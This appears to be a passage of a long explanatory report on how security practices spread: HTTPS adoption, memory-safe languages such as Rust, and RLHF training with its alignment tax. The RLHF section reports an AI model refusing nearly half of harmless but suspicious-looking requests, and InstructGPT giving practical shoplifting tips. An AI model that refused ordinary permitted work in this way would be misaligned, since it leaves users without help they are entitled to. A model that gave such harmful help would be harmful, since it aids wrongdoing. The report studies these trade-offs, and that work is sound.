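*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 30% to 45% of Chrome page loads used HTTPS in 2015, depending on the operating system, and 95% to 99% did by around 2020. Too many things changed in those five years to determine exactly how much each contributed to the increase, but the timing and the differences between sites narrow down the possibilities.

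The labels cannot have started the rise. Felt and colleagues found that HTTPS use on desktop computers grew by more than ten percentage points in 2016, before Chrome labelled any page, and that by February 2017 it accounted for most desktop browsing. If the share was then between 55% and 60%, reaching 95% three years later took 12 or 13 points a year, which is only slightly faster than in 2016 and not an obvious jump. The labels may still have prevented a slowdown, since the remaining site owners were presumably harder to persuade. Some owners will also have acted before the labels appeared, because Chrome announced them in September 2016.

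Let's Encrypt secured a smaller share of page loads than its share of certificates suggests. In January 2019 it had issued 57% of the certificates in use, but in September 2019 it accounted for only 3.7% of the new secure connections made by users of the test version of Firefox. The most popular sites, which receive most of the traffic, had bought certificates elsewhere. The 3.7% somewhat understates its share of browsing, because a page on a small site often opens connections to several large advertising and content companies. Even so, free certificates can't be the main reason that most page loads are now encrypted.

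Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, scanned the million most popular websites in August 2017. HTTPS worked on 60% of the top 10,000 but on only 45% of the rest. Among the smaller sites, adoption was more common where certificates were cheap and where hosting companies supplied HTTPS free and automatically. A site's age made hardly any difference. These are correlations, and the one with hosting may arise because careful owners choose better hosting companies. But when a company switches on HTTPS for all its customers, the owners' attitudes no longer matter much, which fits the result for site age.

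Large and small sites therefore seem to have adopted HTTPS for different reasons. Facebook could easily afford a certificate but needed a reason to do the engineering, and Firesheep, the Snowden leaks and the browser makers gave it several. Small sites had little reason to switch even after that, and they did so when HTTPS became free and someone else installed it for them.

A network effect linked the two groups. An HTTPS page is not fully secure if it loads a script or an advert over HTTP, so browsers downgrade the page or block the insecure part. A newspaper that depended on advertising therefore could not easily switch to HTTPS until its advertising suppliers had. Similarly, a freight railway got little from air brakes while other companies' cars lacked them. Each large supplier that adopted HTTPS made it easier for thousands of sites to follow.

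Pressure from American technology companies also had limits. Japan had the same browsers and free certificates as other countries, but HTTPS was still especially uncommon there at the end of 2016.

### What is still unencrypted

Chrome's HTTPS figures largely stopped growing after 2020. Thompson and colleagues report that in 2025 HTTPS accounted for 95% of page loads on Windows but only 84% on Linux. Most of the shortfall came from private addresses, such as the one people type to change a home router's settings. Excluding private addresses, the share was 98% on Windows, nearly 97% on Linux, and more than 99% on Android and Mac.

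Connections to private addresses are hard to encrypt because nobody owns those addresses. Millions of home routers use the address 192.168.0.1, so a certificate authority cannot check who controls it. The risk is also lower, because an attacker would have to be on the same local network.

Firefox's figures are much lower. *Browser-side HTTPS support now almost complete*, an article by SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, puts the share of encrypted page loads in Firefox at 80%. Part of the gap comes from how the two browsers count. Felt and colleagues reported in 2017 that Chrome's long-running series also counted moves within a page, such as clicking from one Facebook profile to another. If someone opens Facebook, clicks through 18 profiles and then opens one unencrypted page, Chrome's method gives 19 encrypted loads out of 20, or 95%. Firefox counts only full page loads, so it gives one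 out of two, or 50%.

Firefox also leaves out most pages stored from an earlier visit and includes PDF files. Its data came from volunteers, who made up 0.7% of its ordinary users in 2017, while Chrome collected data from everyone who had not opted out. It is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains. Both methods give more weight to popular sites, and a count of all sites can show much less encryption. SIDN found valid certificates on only 48% of .nl websites, although about 30% of .nl domains are parked, meaning they are registered but have no site.

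Some of the remaining public sites are neglected. Thompson and colleagues say that for many organisations switching to HTTPS would not be especially difficult and "simply has not received attention". SIDN suspects that medium-sized sites are the worst, because they tend to have neither a large company's engineers nor a mass-market host to do the work for them. It has no statistics to confirm this. Other sites use HTTP only to forward visitors to an encrypted address.

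Even when 98% of page loads are encrypted, someone who opens 100 pages a day makes two unencrypted connections, and an attacker needs only one to send that person to a fake page or deliver malicious software.

### Chrome's new warning

Google decided that the last few percent of connections would not become encrypted without more pressure. Chrome began trying HTTPS first for typed addresses in 2021 and had offered an optional warning about unencrypted sites since 2022, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025). In October 2025, Google said it would turn the warning on for everyone a year later.

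*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that, as planned, Chrome now asks all users for permission before it opens an unencrypted public site, unless they turn the setting off. The old label appeared only after the connection had been made, when an attacker might already have read or changed the data. It never appeared for a connection that lasted a fraction of a second before forwarding the visitor elsewhere.

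Google designed the warning to be rare. It does not appear for private addresses, and Chrome doesn't repeat it for a site the user visits at least every two weeks. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in Google's early figures, nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. People who rarely see a warning are less likely to start clicking through it without reading.

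Those figures measure how little the warning bothers users, and it is too early to know how many more sites will switch because of it. Before the launch, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads, so some sites may have switched early. Safari, Firefox and Edge do not yet show similar warnings by default. Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning* lists theirs as optional.

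The requirements for sites that already use HTTPS are also becoming stricter. By 2029, publicly trusted certificates may last no longer than 47 days, so an owner who renews by hand will have to do so about eight times a year. Few small sites could have coped with such a rule in 2015, when each renewal cost money and could take an hour, but automation has made it reasonable for most of them.

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, sets a nearer deadline. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on an authority's P-256 key, a widely used type. The change is part of a move to encryption that future quantum computers could not break. The NSA had also just called for a faster move, but Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that its advice was for operators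 of national security systems and that officials saw no immediate threat. Google's deadline applies to public websites in every country, and their owners have a little over three months to replace the affected certificates.

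## Memory-safe programming languages

HTTPS protects data between two computers, but it can't protect either computer from flaws in its own software. Many of the most serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors. Some, such as Java, took over much of business programming decades ago because they made programmers' work easier. Developers of operating systems and browsers kept using C and C++, which allow memory errors, and have only recently begun to replace them with Rust.

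### How a memory error happens

Suppose a program sets aside eight bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a user's name. The next byte records whether the user is an administrator: 0 means no, and anything else means yes. Someone types a nine-letter name that ends in "a". The first eight letters fill the buffer, and the ninth overwrites the next byte. Computers store the letter "a" as the number 97, which isn't 0, so the program treats this user as an administrator.

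C allows this because it doesn't check a write against the length of the buffer. It works out an address by counting from the start of the buffer and stores the letter there. A check would take a little time at every access, and the designers of C were writing an operating system for the slow computers of the early 1970s, so they left checks to the programmer. C++ grew out of C and kept this behaviour.

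Reading too far in memory can be just as harmful. Heartbleed, a flaw that forced many websites to replace their certificates in 2014, let an attacker send a short message that overstated its length, and the server replied with whatever lay next to the message in its memory. *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (Fozi, 2025) cites a US government report that links Heartbleed to the theft of millions of hospital patients' records.

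Memory errors are easy to miss. Runtime Verification, a software company, describes a Linux flaw in which one piece of code counted items to set a buffer's size, and another then wrote more into the buffer than the count allowed for. The Google-led project behind the Chrome browser traced 70% of its serious security bugs to memory errors in C and C++. According to CPO Magazine, about 70% of vulnerabilities at Microsoft involved memory safety in 2016, and the share later fell to 50%.

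### Garbage collection and ownership

Java and Rust both stop the nine-letter name by checking each position against the buffer's length. They differ in how they handle memory a program has finished with.

In C, the programmer has to "free" each piece of memory exactly once, after its last use. If the program frees it too early, it may later read or overwrite data that belongs to something else. If the program never frees it, the computer's memory slowly fills up. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, was originally written in Zig, which also leaves this job to the programmer. Bun (2026) explains that its developers had to ask, for every piece of memory, where the program would free it and how to ensure this happened only once. They ran automated tests around the clock but still had to fix several uses of freed memory and a write past the end of a buffer in a single release.

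Java manages memory automatically. A "garbage collector" runs alongside the program and frees any memory the program can no longer reach. The idea dates from around 1960, and Java, which appeared in 1995, made it common in business software. Python, JavaScript and C# also manage memory automatically.

Memory-safe languages spread mainly because they saved programmers' time. A company that adopted Java paid for fewer hours of tracking memory and hunting for crashes, and it kept those savings even if its customers had never heard of memory safety. Government campaigns for memory-safe languages came decades later, so they can't explain why the languages spread.

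Garbage collection uses processor time and extra memory, though, and it can pause the program at moments the programmer doesn't choose. Payroll software can tolerate a short pause, but the code that feeds sound to a phone's speaker may not be able to. Operating systems also need precise control over memory to work with hardware. Fozi quotes Stuart Madnick of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who says that faster computers have made the speed of C and C++ less important for many programs. But even a small speed advantage can save a lot of money in programs that need huge amounts of computing, such as some AI models.

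Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, has no garbage collector. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the machine, enforces rules about who may use each piece of memory:

- Each piece of memory has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of use.
- The owner can hand the memory to another part of the program, but can't use it afterwards.
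- Other parts can borrow the memory, but not for longer than its owner exists. Either several parts may read it or one part may change it.

The compiler rejects code that breaks these rules. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a function that creates a buffer and returns it to its caller. In Zig, the requirement that the caller free the buffer appears only in a comment, and code that never frees it still compiles. In Rust, the caller becomes the buffer's owner, and the program frees the buffer automatically.

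The compiler cannot check some operations, such as controlling hardware or calling C code. Programmers have to put these in blocks marked "unsafe", so reviewers at least know where to look.

### Google's results with Android

Google began moving new development of Android, its phone operating system, to memory-safe languages around 2019. That year, memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). In September 2024, Google reported that the share for that year was 24%, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put it below 20% for 2025.

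The number of memory flaws fell along with their share of all vulnerabilities. The Hacker News counts 223 in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. Google's estimate for 2024 was 36, projected from 27 by September, which is 84% below the 2019 count. The same figures imply that other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114, which also lowered the share. If those had stayed at 70, memory flaws would have made up 34% of the total in 2024 instead of 24%.

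Rust explains only part of the fall in Android's share of memory errors. Android's developers also write new code in Java and Kotlin, and Google was making its old C and C++ code safer at the same time. The share fell below 70% in 2022, when Google's developers were still adding far more C++ than Rust.

Fewer vulnerabilities mostly benefit Android's users, but Vander Stoep reports that Rust also saved Google's programmers time. Another programmer reviews each change to Android and may ask for revisions. If a change causes trouble later, the team can "roll it back", or undo it. Compared with C++ changes, Rust changes:

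- needed about 20% fewer revisions;
- spent about 25% less time in review;
- had about a quarter of the rollback rate, for medium and large changes.

If these savings come from the language itself and exceed what Google spends on training and tools, Rust pays for itself even without counting any attacks it prevents.

Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, made only by Android's own platform developers. Many of them write both languages, so it is less likely that Rust did better because it attracted better programmers. Rust's rollback rate also kept falling from 2023 to 2025, as its use grew. If teams had started with the easiest jobs, Rust's advantage should have shrunk as they moved on to harder ones.

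The comparison has gaps. Google collected the data itself, and it publicly supports Rust, including with a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation. Nobody assigned projects to the two languages at random. A C++ change often has to fit into old, complicated code, while a Rust change of the same size may belong to a new component with fewer connections to the rest of the system. The measures also leave out the hours programmers spend learning Rust and writing the code. Google's chart of rollbacks has no scale, so it is hard to estimate how many rollbacks Rust avoids. A drop from 4% to 1% would avoid 30 rollbacks per 1,000 changes, but a drop from 0.4% to 0.1% would avoid only three.

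A difference in difficulty could plausibly explain 20% fewer revisions, but it would have to be very large to explain a fourfold difference in rollbacks. Rust therefore probably made changes more reliable, though perhaps by less than a factor of four.

### One near miss in five million lines

Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in about 5 million lines. Google found it before public release, in a program that reads AVIF images. Android's memory allocator, which places unusable "guard pages" around large buffers, would have turned an attack into a crash.

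One case is very little to base a rate on, and standard statistics for rare events put the plausible range at roughly 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. The age of the code is a bigger source of uncertainty, because people have searched Android's C and C++ for much longer than its Rust. But even if the Rust code contains 100 more undiscovered memory vulnerabilities, it would have about 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the C and C++ figure. The evidence that Rust has far fewer memory flaws is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact rate.

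The estimate is also evidence against the common objection that unsafe blocks defeat the purpose of Rust. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If that code were as error-prone as C, it would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but Google has found one.

### What Rust costs

Most published figures on Rust come from companies that chose it, and teams that tried Rust and gave up have less reason to publish their results. Independent evidence is mainly expert opinion and lists of likely costs.

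Learning is one of those costs. Fozi notes that programmers who have built careers on C and C++ may be reluctant to switch. At Google, Rust's advantage in review time grew sharply between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects that the team had simply become better at Rust. A company that tries Rust for one short project may pay for the training without ever seeing the savings.

Compiling can be slow as well. Anthropic describes two projects in which AI agents translated code, one into Rust and one into TypeScript, a version of JavaScript. The TypeScript compiler could check code in seconds, so the agents ran it constantly. Rust's build tool took minutes, so the developer stopped the agents from running it until a later stage. The Rust project was several times larger, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the languages, but waiting for the compiler slows programmers down every day.

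Mixing languages adds work, because programmers must write and maintain the connection between Rust and C code by hand. The Rust compiler can't check what the C code does, and a memory error there can corrupt the Rust code's data, because both usually share the same memory. An organisation that switches gradually therefore has to work with two languages for years without the full protection of the safer one. SoS-VO's *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities* lists training, tools, restructuring and dependence on other people's code among the difficulties that US agencies acknowledge.

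### Why old code stays

Google has hundreds of millions of lines of C++ and has called rewriting all of it "impractical". Anthropic estimates that translating a million lines has traditionally cost $3 million to $4 million over about four years. During that time, a company has to maintain two versions, and customers get no new features from the work.

Suppose rewriting a program in a memory-safe language costs $3.5 million and saves the company $100,000 a year in crashes and security fixes. It also spares 10 million users an average of 5 cents each a year in expected harm, or $500,000 a year in total. The rewrite pays for itself in about six years if users' savings are included, but the company would need 35 years to recover the cost from its own savings. The company can't easily charge more for the safer version, because customers rarely know what language a program is written in. Software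 licences also usually disclaim liability for most of the harm.

Google argues that most old code doesn't need rewriting. Programmers find and fix flaws over time, so code they otherwise leave alone becomes safer. If vulnerabilities last an average of L years and disappear at a steady rate, the share remaining after t years is e^(−t/L). Google uses an average of 2.5 years for Android and Chrome. At that rate, half the flaws are gone after 1.7 years, and the number falls by a factor of e², or 7.4, after five years. With the longer lifetimes researchers measured in open-source software, the five-year factor is 3.4. Most memory flaws are therefore in new or recently changed code, and a company can prevent those by writing new code in a safe language.

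To test the idea, Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years while new code shifts to memory-safe languages over ten years. In the simulation, memory vulnerabilities fell sharply even though the total amount of unsafe code grew. Android followed a similar pattern. Most of its code was still unsafe in 2024, but far fewer memory flaws were being found.

The argument works for software that many people search and repair, such as Android. In an abandoned program, flaws don't disappear because the code gets older. Measured lifetimes also cover only the flaws that somebody found, so they are weak evidence about those that nobody has noticed. A company with ten times as much five-year-old code as new code could still have more flaws in the old code, even at Google's more favourable factor of 7.4.

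Google has replaced some old code where an attack would do the most harm. Chrome now uses Rust to read PNG images and web fonts, which can come from any website. In April 2026, Google also added Rust code to the Pixel 10's modem to read DNS replies, which give the numerical addresses for website names, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*. Replacing only these small, exposed parts avoids most of the work of a full rewrite.

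### Government guidance and the Cyber Resilience Act

The US government has mostly relied on persuasion. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a list of bad practices for companies whose software supports critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* reported that these companies had until 1 January 2026 to publish a "memory safety roadmap", a plan for removing memory flaws from their most important code. The revised version, CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), kept essentially the same deadline. It advises against starting new products in C or C++ when a memory-safe language is readily available, and exempts products from the roadmap if their announced end of support is before 2030.

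The document is explicitly non-binding, so a company that missed the deadline broke no rule. In June 2025, the National Security Agency and CISA published further advice, which stresses that adopting a safe language doesn't require a complete rewrite (NSA, 2025). It's unclear how many companies complied. As of May 2026, tamnd (2026) had found no official tally of roadmaps, though this is a weak source because it is a set of personal notes.

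CISA still promotes the approach. In September 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) described the agency's call for software makers to remove recurring flaws at the source and so take the burden off their customers. But Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, two former leaders of CISA's campaign, now have their own organisation. *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) credits them with helping to persuade hundreds of companies to sign a pledge to build safer products. Memory safety roadmaps have a deadline, but each company chooses its own target, whereas the carmakers' pledge on automatic braking set a common one.

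The European Union has passed a mandate, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products that contain software. It entered into force in December 2024, and the duty to report vulnerabilities and incidents began on 11 September 2026, according to Willkie's *European Commission issues guidance to help businesses comply with the CRA* (2026). The wider requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The Act doesn't require companies to use a particular language. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces its main demands, including security appropriate to the risk and no *known* exploitable vulnerabilities when a product goes on sale. A company can therefore keep using C++ as long as it manages the risk and fixes the flaws it knows about. But the Act makes flaws more expensive, because the company has to deal with them throughout the product's support period and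 meet a 24-hour deadline for urgent reports. This strengthens the case for preventing flaws, especially in new products. TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* says that products already on the market before the 2027 date are generally exempt from the wider requirements unless their makers substantially modify them.

### AI finds flaws in bulk

When AI helped find a single vulnerability in OpenSSL, the encryption software that had contained Heartbleed, Google (2024) called it a milestone. By September 2026, so many vulnerability reports were arriving that CISA ended its weekly roundups to concentrate on the most urgent flaws (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). Android's November 2026 updates fixed more than 200 flaws of all kinds (Arghire, 2026, *Android’s November 2026 Updates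 Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

Finding flaws in bulk makes unsafe code more work to maintain, because somebody has to check each report, write a fix and send it to users. If maintainers fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, old code will become safe sooner than the 2.5-year average in Google's argument implies. If they can't keep up, attackers, who also use AI, can more easily find and exploit flaws that were fairly harmless while nobody knew about them.

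Rust code has flaws too. The language can't stop a programmer from forgetting to check a password, for example. In August, Openwall (2026) published the results of an AI search of Rust software, which had confirmed 63 findings by reproducing each one in a running program. The searchers had sent 71 reports to maintainers, who had fixed or otherwise resolved 33 of the problems. Some of the findings were "panics", where a Rust program stops itself after an error. An attacker can sometimes use a panic to shut down a service, but this is usually much less dangerous than being able to overwrite memory.

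### AI translates old code

AI has also made translating code much cheaper. Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, used its own models to move Bun from Zig to Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that AI agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Getting the result to compile and pass Bun's tests took longer, but the whole project took less than two weeks and produced about a million lines of code.

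The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, roughly a twentieth of the $3 million to $4 million for the traditional approach. Nineteen new faults appeared after the team adopted the Rust version, and all have been fixed. In a test that repeated the same task 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609, and Bun ran 2% to 5% faster on typical work. As in Android, about 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks.

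Anthropic sells the models that did this work, and the $165,000 leaves out the developers' time. Bun was also unusually well suited to translation because it had a large test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. But the cost has clearly fallen a lot. GitHub used AI agents to move part of its Copilot coding assistant to 800,000 lines of Rust, and Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that such a large rewrite wasn't affordable before agents.

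In the earlier example, the company would have needed 35 years to recover $3.5 million at $100,000 a year. If the translation costs $165,000, it needs about 20 months. If AI-driven discovery also doubles what the company spends on fixing memory flaws, the saving doubles too and it needs about ten months. The rewrite is now worth doing even though the company still ignores the harm to its users, just as encryption became worthwhile for small websites once Let's Encrypt made certificates free.

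One way to check the translation of a program without good tests is differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for differences in what they do. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fuzzing for Porting Programs* (2025) describes an AI translation of Zopfli, a compression program, that gave identical results on every input tested. Google used the method on giflib, a C library for GIF images. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version was as fast as the original but that the AI's work still needed human oversight. Fuzzing can miss a difference that only a rare input reveals, and a faithful translation also copies any mistakes in the program's logic.

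Cheap translation helps least with free libraries that thousands of companies use and a few volunteers maintain. The volunteers receive almost none of the benefit, and even a free translation leaves them with a lot of unfamiliar code to check and maintain, perhaps in a language they don't know. Each company that uses the library would benefit, but it can wait for another company to pay. Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* proposes a coordinated effort to translate such libraries into Rust with AI. The donation-funded nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt already runs a smaller project, Prossimo, which *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) describes as bringing memory safety to critical software infrastructure.

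## Training AI models on human feedback

Java spread because it saved programmers time, and it also reduced memory errors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) spread in a similar way. Researchers developed it as an alignment technique, and AI companies adopted it because it turned language models into products customers would pay for. It has since become the standard example of a negative alignment tax. But its safety benefit depends on what the people giving feedback reward, and they don't always reward safety.

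### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more ideas for stories. One writing exercise often follows another on a web page, so more ideas were a sensible prediction, even though the user had asked for a story.

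The OpenAI team trained GPT-3 further in three steps and called the result InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings a second model, the reward model, learned to give any answer a score.
3. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. The training procedure then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

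If one answer scores d points higher than another, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 73% for a one-point lead and 88% for a two-point lead. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the scores reflect what most of them preferred rather than a fixed standard.

The third step needs a brake. The reward model copies the raters' judgment imperfectly, and a language model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well without being good. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point:

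reward = score − β × ln(probability of the answer now ÷ probability at the start)

They set β to 0.02. If training makes an answer 100 times more likely, the penalty is 0.02 × 4.6, or about 0.09 points.

### From alignment research to a product

Researchers had earlier used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games because people can often recognise good behaviour that nobody can define precisely enough for a computer to measure. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT had become the default model on the company's programming interface, the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product.

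The commercial case for this training was strong. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Running costs rise roughly with the number of parameters, so customers could get answers they liked better from a model that was much cheaper to run. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

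Most of the judges were contractors whose preferences had shaped the model, which might have biased the result. But a separate group who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The comparison measured how much people liked the answers, not how much the model knew. OpenAI described the training as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had.

RLHF was also cheap. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. Jan Leike, a co-author, has put the full cost, including engineers and contractors, at 5% to 20% of the total for the model. In the adoption rule, c was small and b was large, so RLHF paid for itself even for a developer that ignored all harm to outsiders.

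Other developers reached the same conclusion. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, observes in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that the leading labs all use RLHF, or a variant in which an AI system supplies the feedback, because they couldn't compete without it.

Models trained on human feedback sold mainly because they were more helpful. During training, OpenAI put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, and safety improved less. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less when it didn't, and far more when the prompt asked for offensive language. When someone asked how to shoplift without getting caught, GPT-3 replied with a list of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT gave practical tips. OpenAI acknowledged that models trained to follow instructions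 may be easier to misuse. Training them to refuse dangerous requests came later and has its own drawbacks.

Ouyang and colleagues also point out that the model learned the preferences of contractors, OpenAI's researchers and its customers, but not those of the wider public, whom its answers might affect.

### Losses on benchmarks

InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests, and the team called this an alignment tax. Their fix was to mix the original kind of training, predicting the next word of ordinary text, into the third step. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter model when each question came with a few worked examples:

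| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible next sentence (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The fix recovered most of the losses, but it doubled the training time of the third step. It also worked less well without the worked examples, where the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. The fix reversed some of the gain in truthfulness too. With one style of prompt, the share of answers to trick questions that were both true and informative fell from 59% to 32%, though with the usual style it fell only from 75% to 69%. Strengthening the brake instead, even by setting β to 100 times its normal value, did not restore a smaller model's scores.

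Customers probably noticed little of this loss of performance. The tests mostly cover classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A loss matters to adoption only if it reaches b, and most of this one didn't.

Lin and colleagues studied such losses more systematically in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023). According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and the remedy that worked best was averaging two models. The developer keeps a copy of the model from before RLHF and takes a weighted average of each parameter in the two versions. With equal weights, a parameter that RLHF moved from 1.0 to 1.4 becomes 1.2. Averaging preserves more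 of the old abilities but loses some of the new behaviour, and a small loss of the old abilities remains.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, can lose much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with refusals. They used two sets of examples, one with long reasoning before each refusal and the other with only a short, fixed thought.

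| Version of the model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model almost completely safe on this test, but left it worse at reasoning than it was before it was trained to reason. In the first two rows, training for capability more than tripled the rate of harmful answers, so part of the reasoning loss that seems to come from making the model safe comes from repairing damage done in the previous stage.

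Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this sequence of training. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it used imitation of fixed examples, not RLHF, and training a model on one curt pattern 1,000 times may simply weaken its ability to reason at length. One of their own results is consistent with this explanation. When the team used the long refusals, which came from a DeepSeek model, to train a model that had already learned from a DeepSeek model, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell by only one percentage point.

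Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this explanation. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite the safety examples in its own words and trained it on the rewritten versions. Training on rewritten short refusals lowered its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 48.7%, while training on the original wording lowered it to 18.5%. The model was nearly as safe either way (96.3% safe answers against 99.5%). So about three quarters of the loss came from the unfamiliar style of the examples rather than the refusals themselves. With another set of examples, though, rewriting recovered only about 3 points of a 17-point loss.

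In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced the loss of general ability from safety training to almost zero. Their method trains a model on safety and reasoning together. At each step, it computes one parameter change that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would damage reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its general ability score fell only slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8.

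The version with those scores, however, refused 47.7% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 4.7% before training. Extra training on harmless requests brought this down to 22.3%. Customers are more likely to notice when the model refuses to explain how to kill a computer process than when it loses a point on a maths test.

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, and they measured different things. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together, and that the evidence doesn't justify assuming usefulness must fall. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the alignment tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative. This fits the results since 2022, in which researchers have repeatedly found a large loss and then removed most of it with better training. The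 remaining loss is usually small but seldom exactly zero.

### A geometric account of the trade-off

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of when safety and capability conflict. A model represents whatever it is processing as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model's behaviour safer and that moving it in another makes the model more capable. Alignment training can move the point only a limited distance, B, because of brakes like the one in RLHF. If α is the angle between the two directions, the largest gain in safety (ΔS) that goes with a given change in capability (ΔC) is:

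ΔS = ΔC × cos α + sin α × √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose B is 10. There are three kinds of case:

- At 90°, the directions are independent. The developer can gain the full 10 units of safety with no change in capability.
- At 60°, they partly agree. Gaining the full 10 units of safety also adds 5 units of capability, which is a negative alignment tax.
- At 120°, they partly conflict. The developer can gain 8.7 units of safety at no cost, but the last 1.3 units cost 5 units of capability.

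The third case is the most interesting for adoption. A developer that protects capability above all else, as the method of Sun and colleagues tries to do, still gets most of the available safety. It gives up only the last part, where each further gain in safety requires a large loss of capability.

Young describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off, but at zero the formula gives ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Full conflict occurs at 180°. Young's "tax rate" is the square of cos α, so it equals 0.25 at both 60° and 120° and cannot distinguish a technique that helps capability from one that harms it. Anyone using the theory to predict losses would need to keep the sign of cos α.

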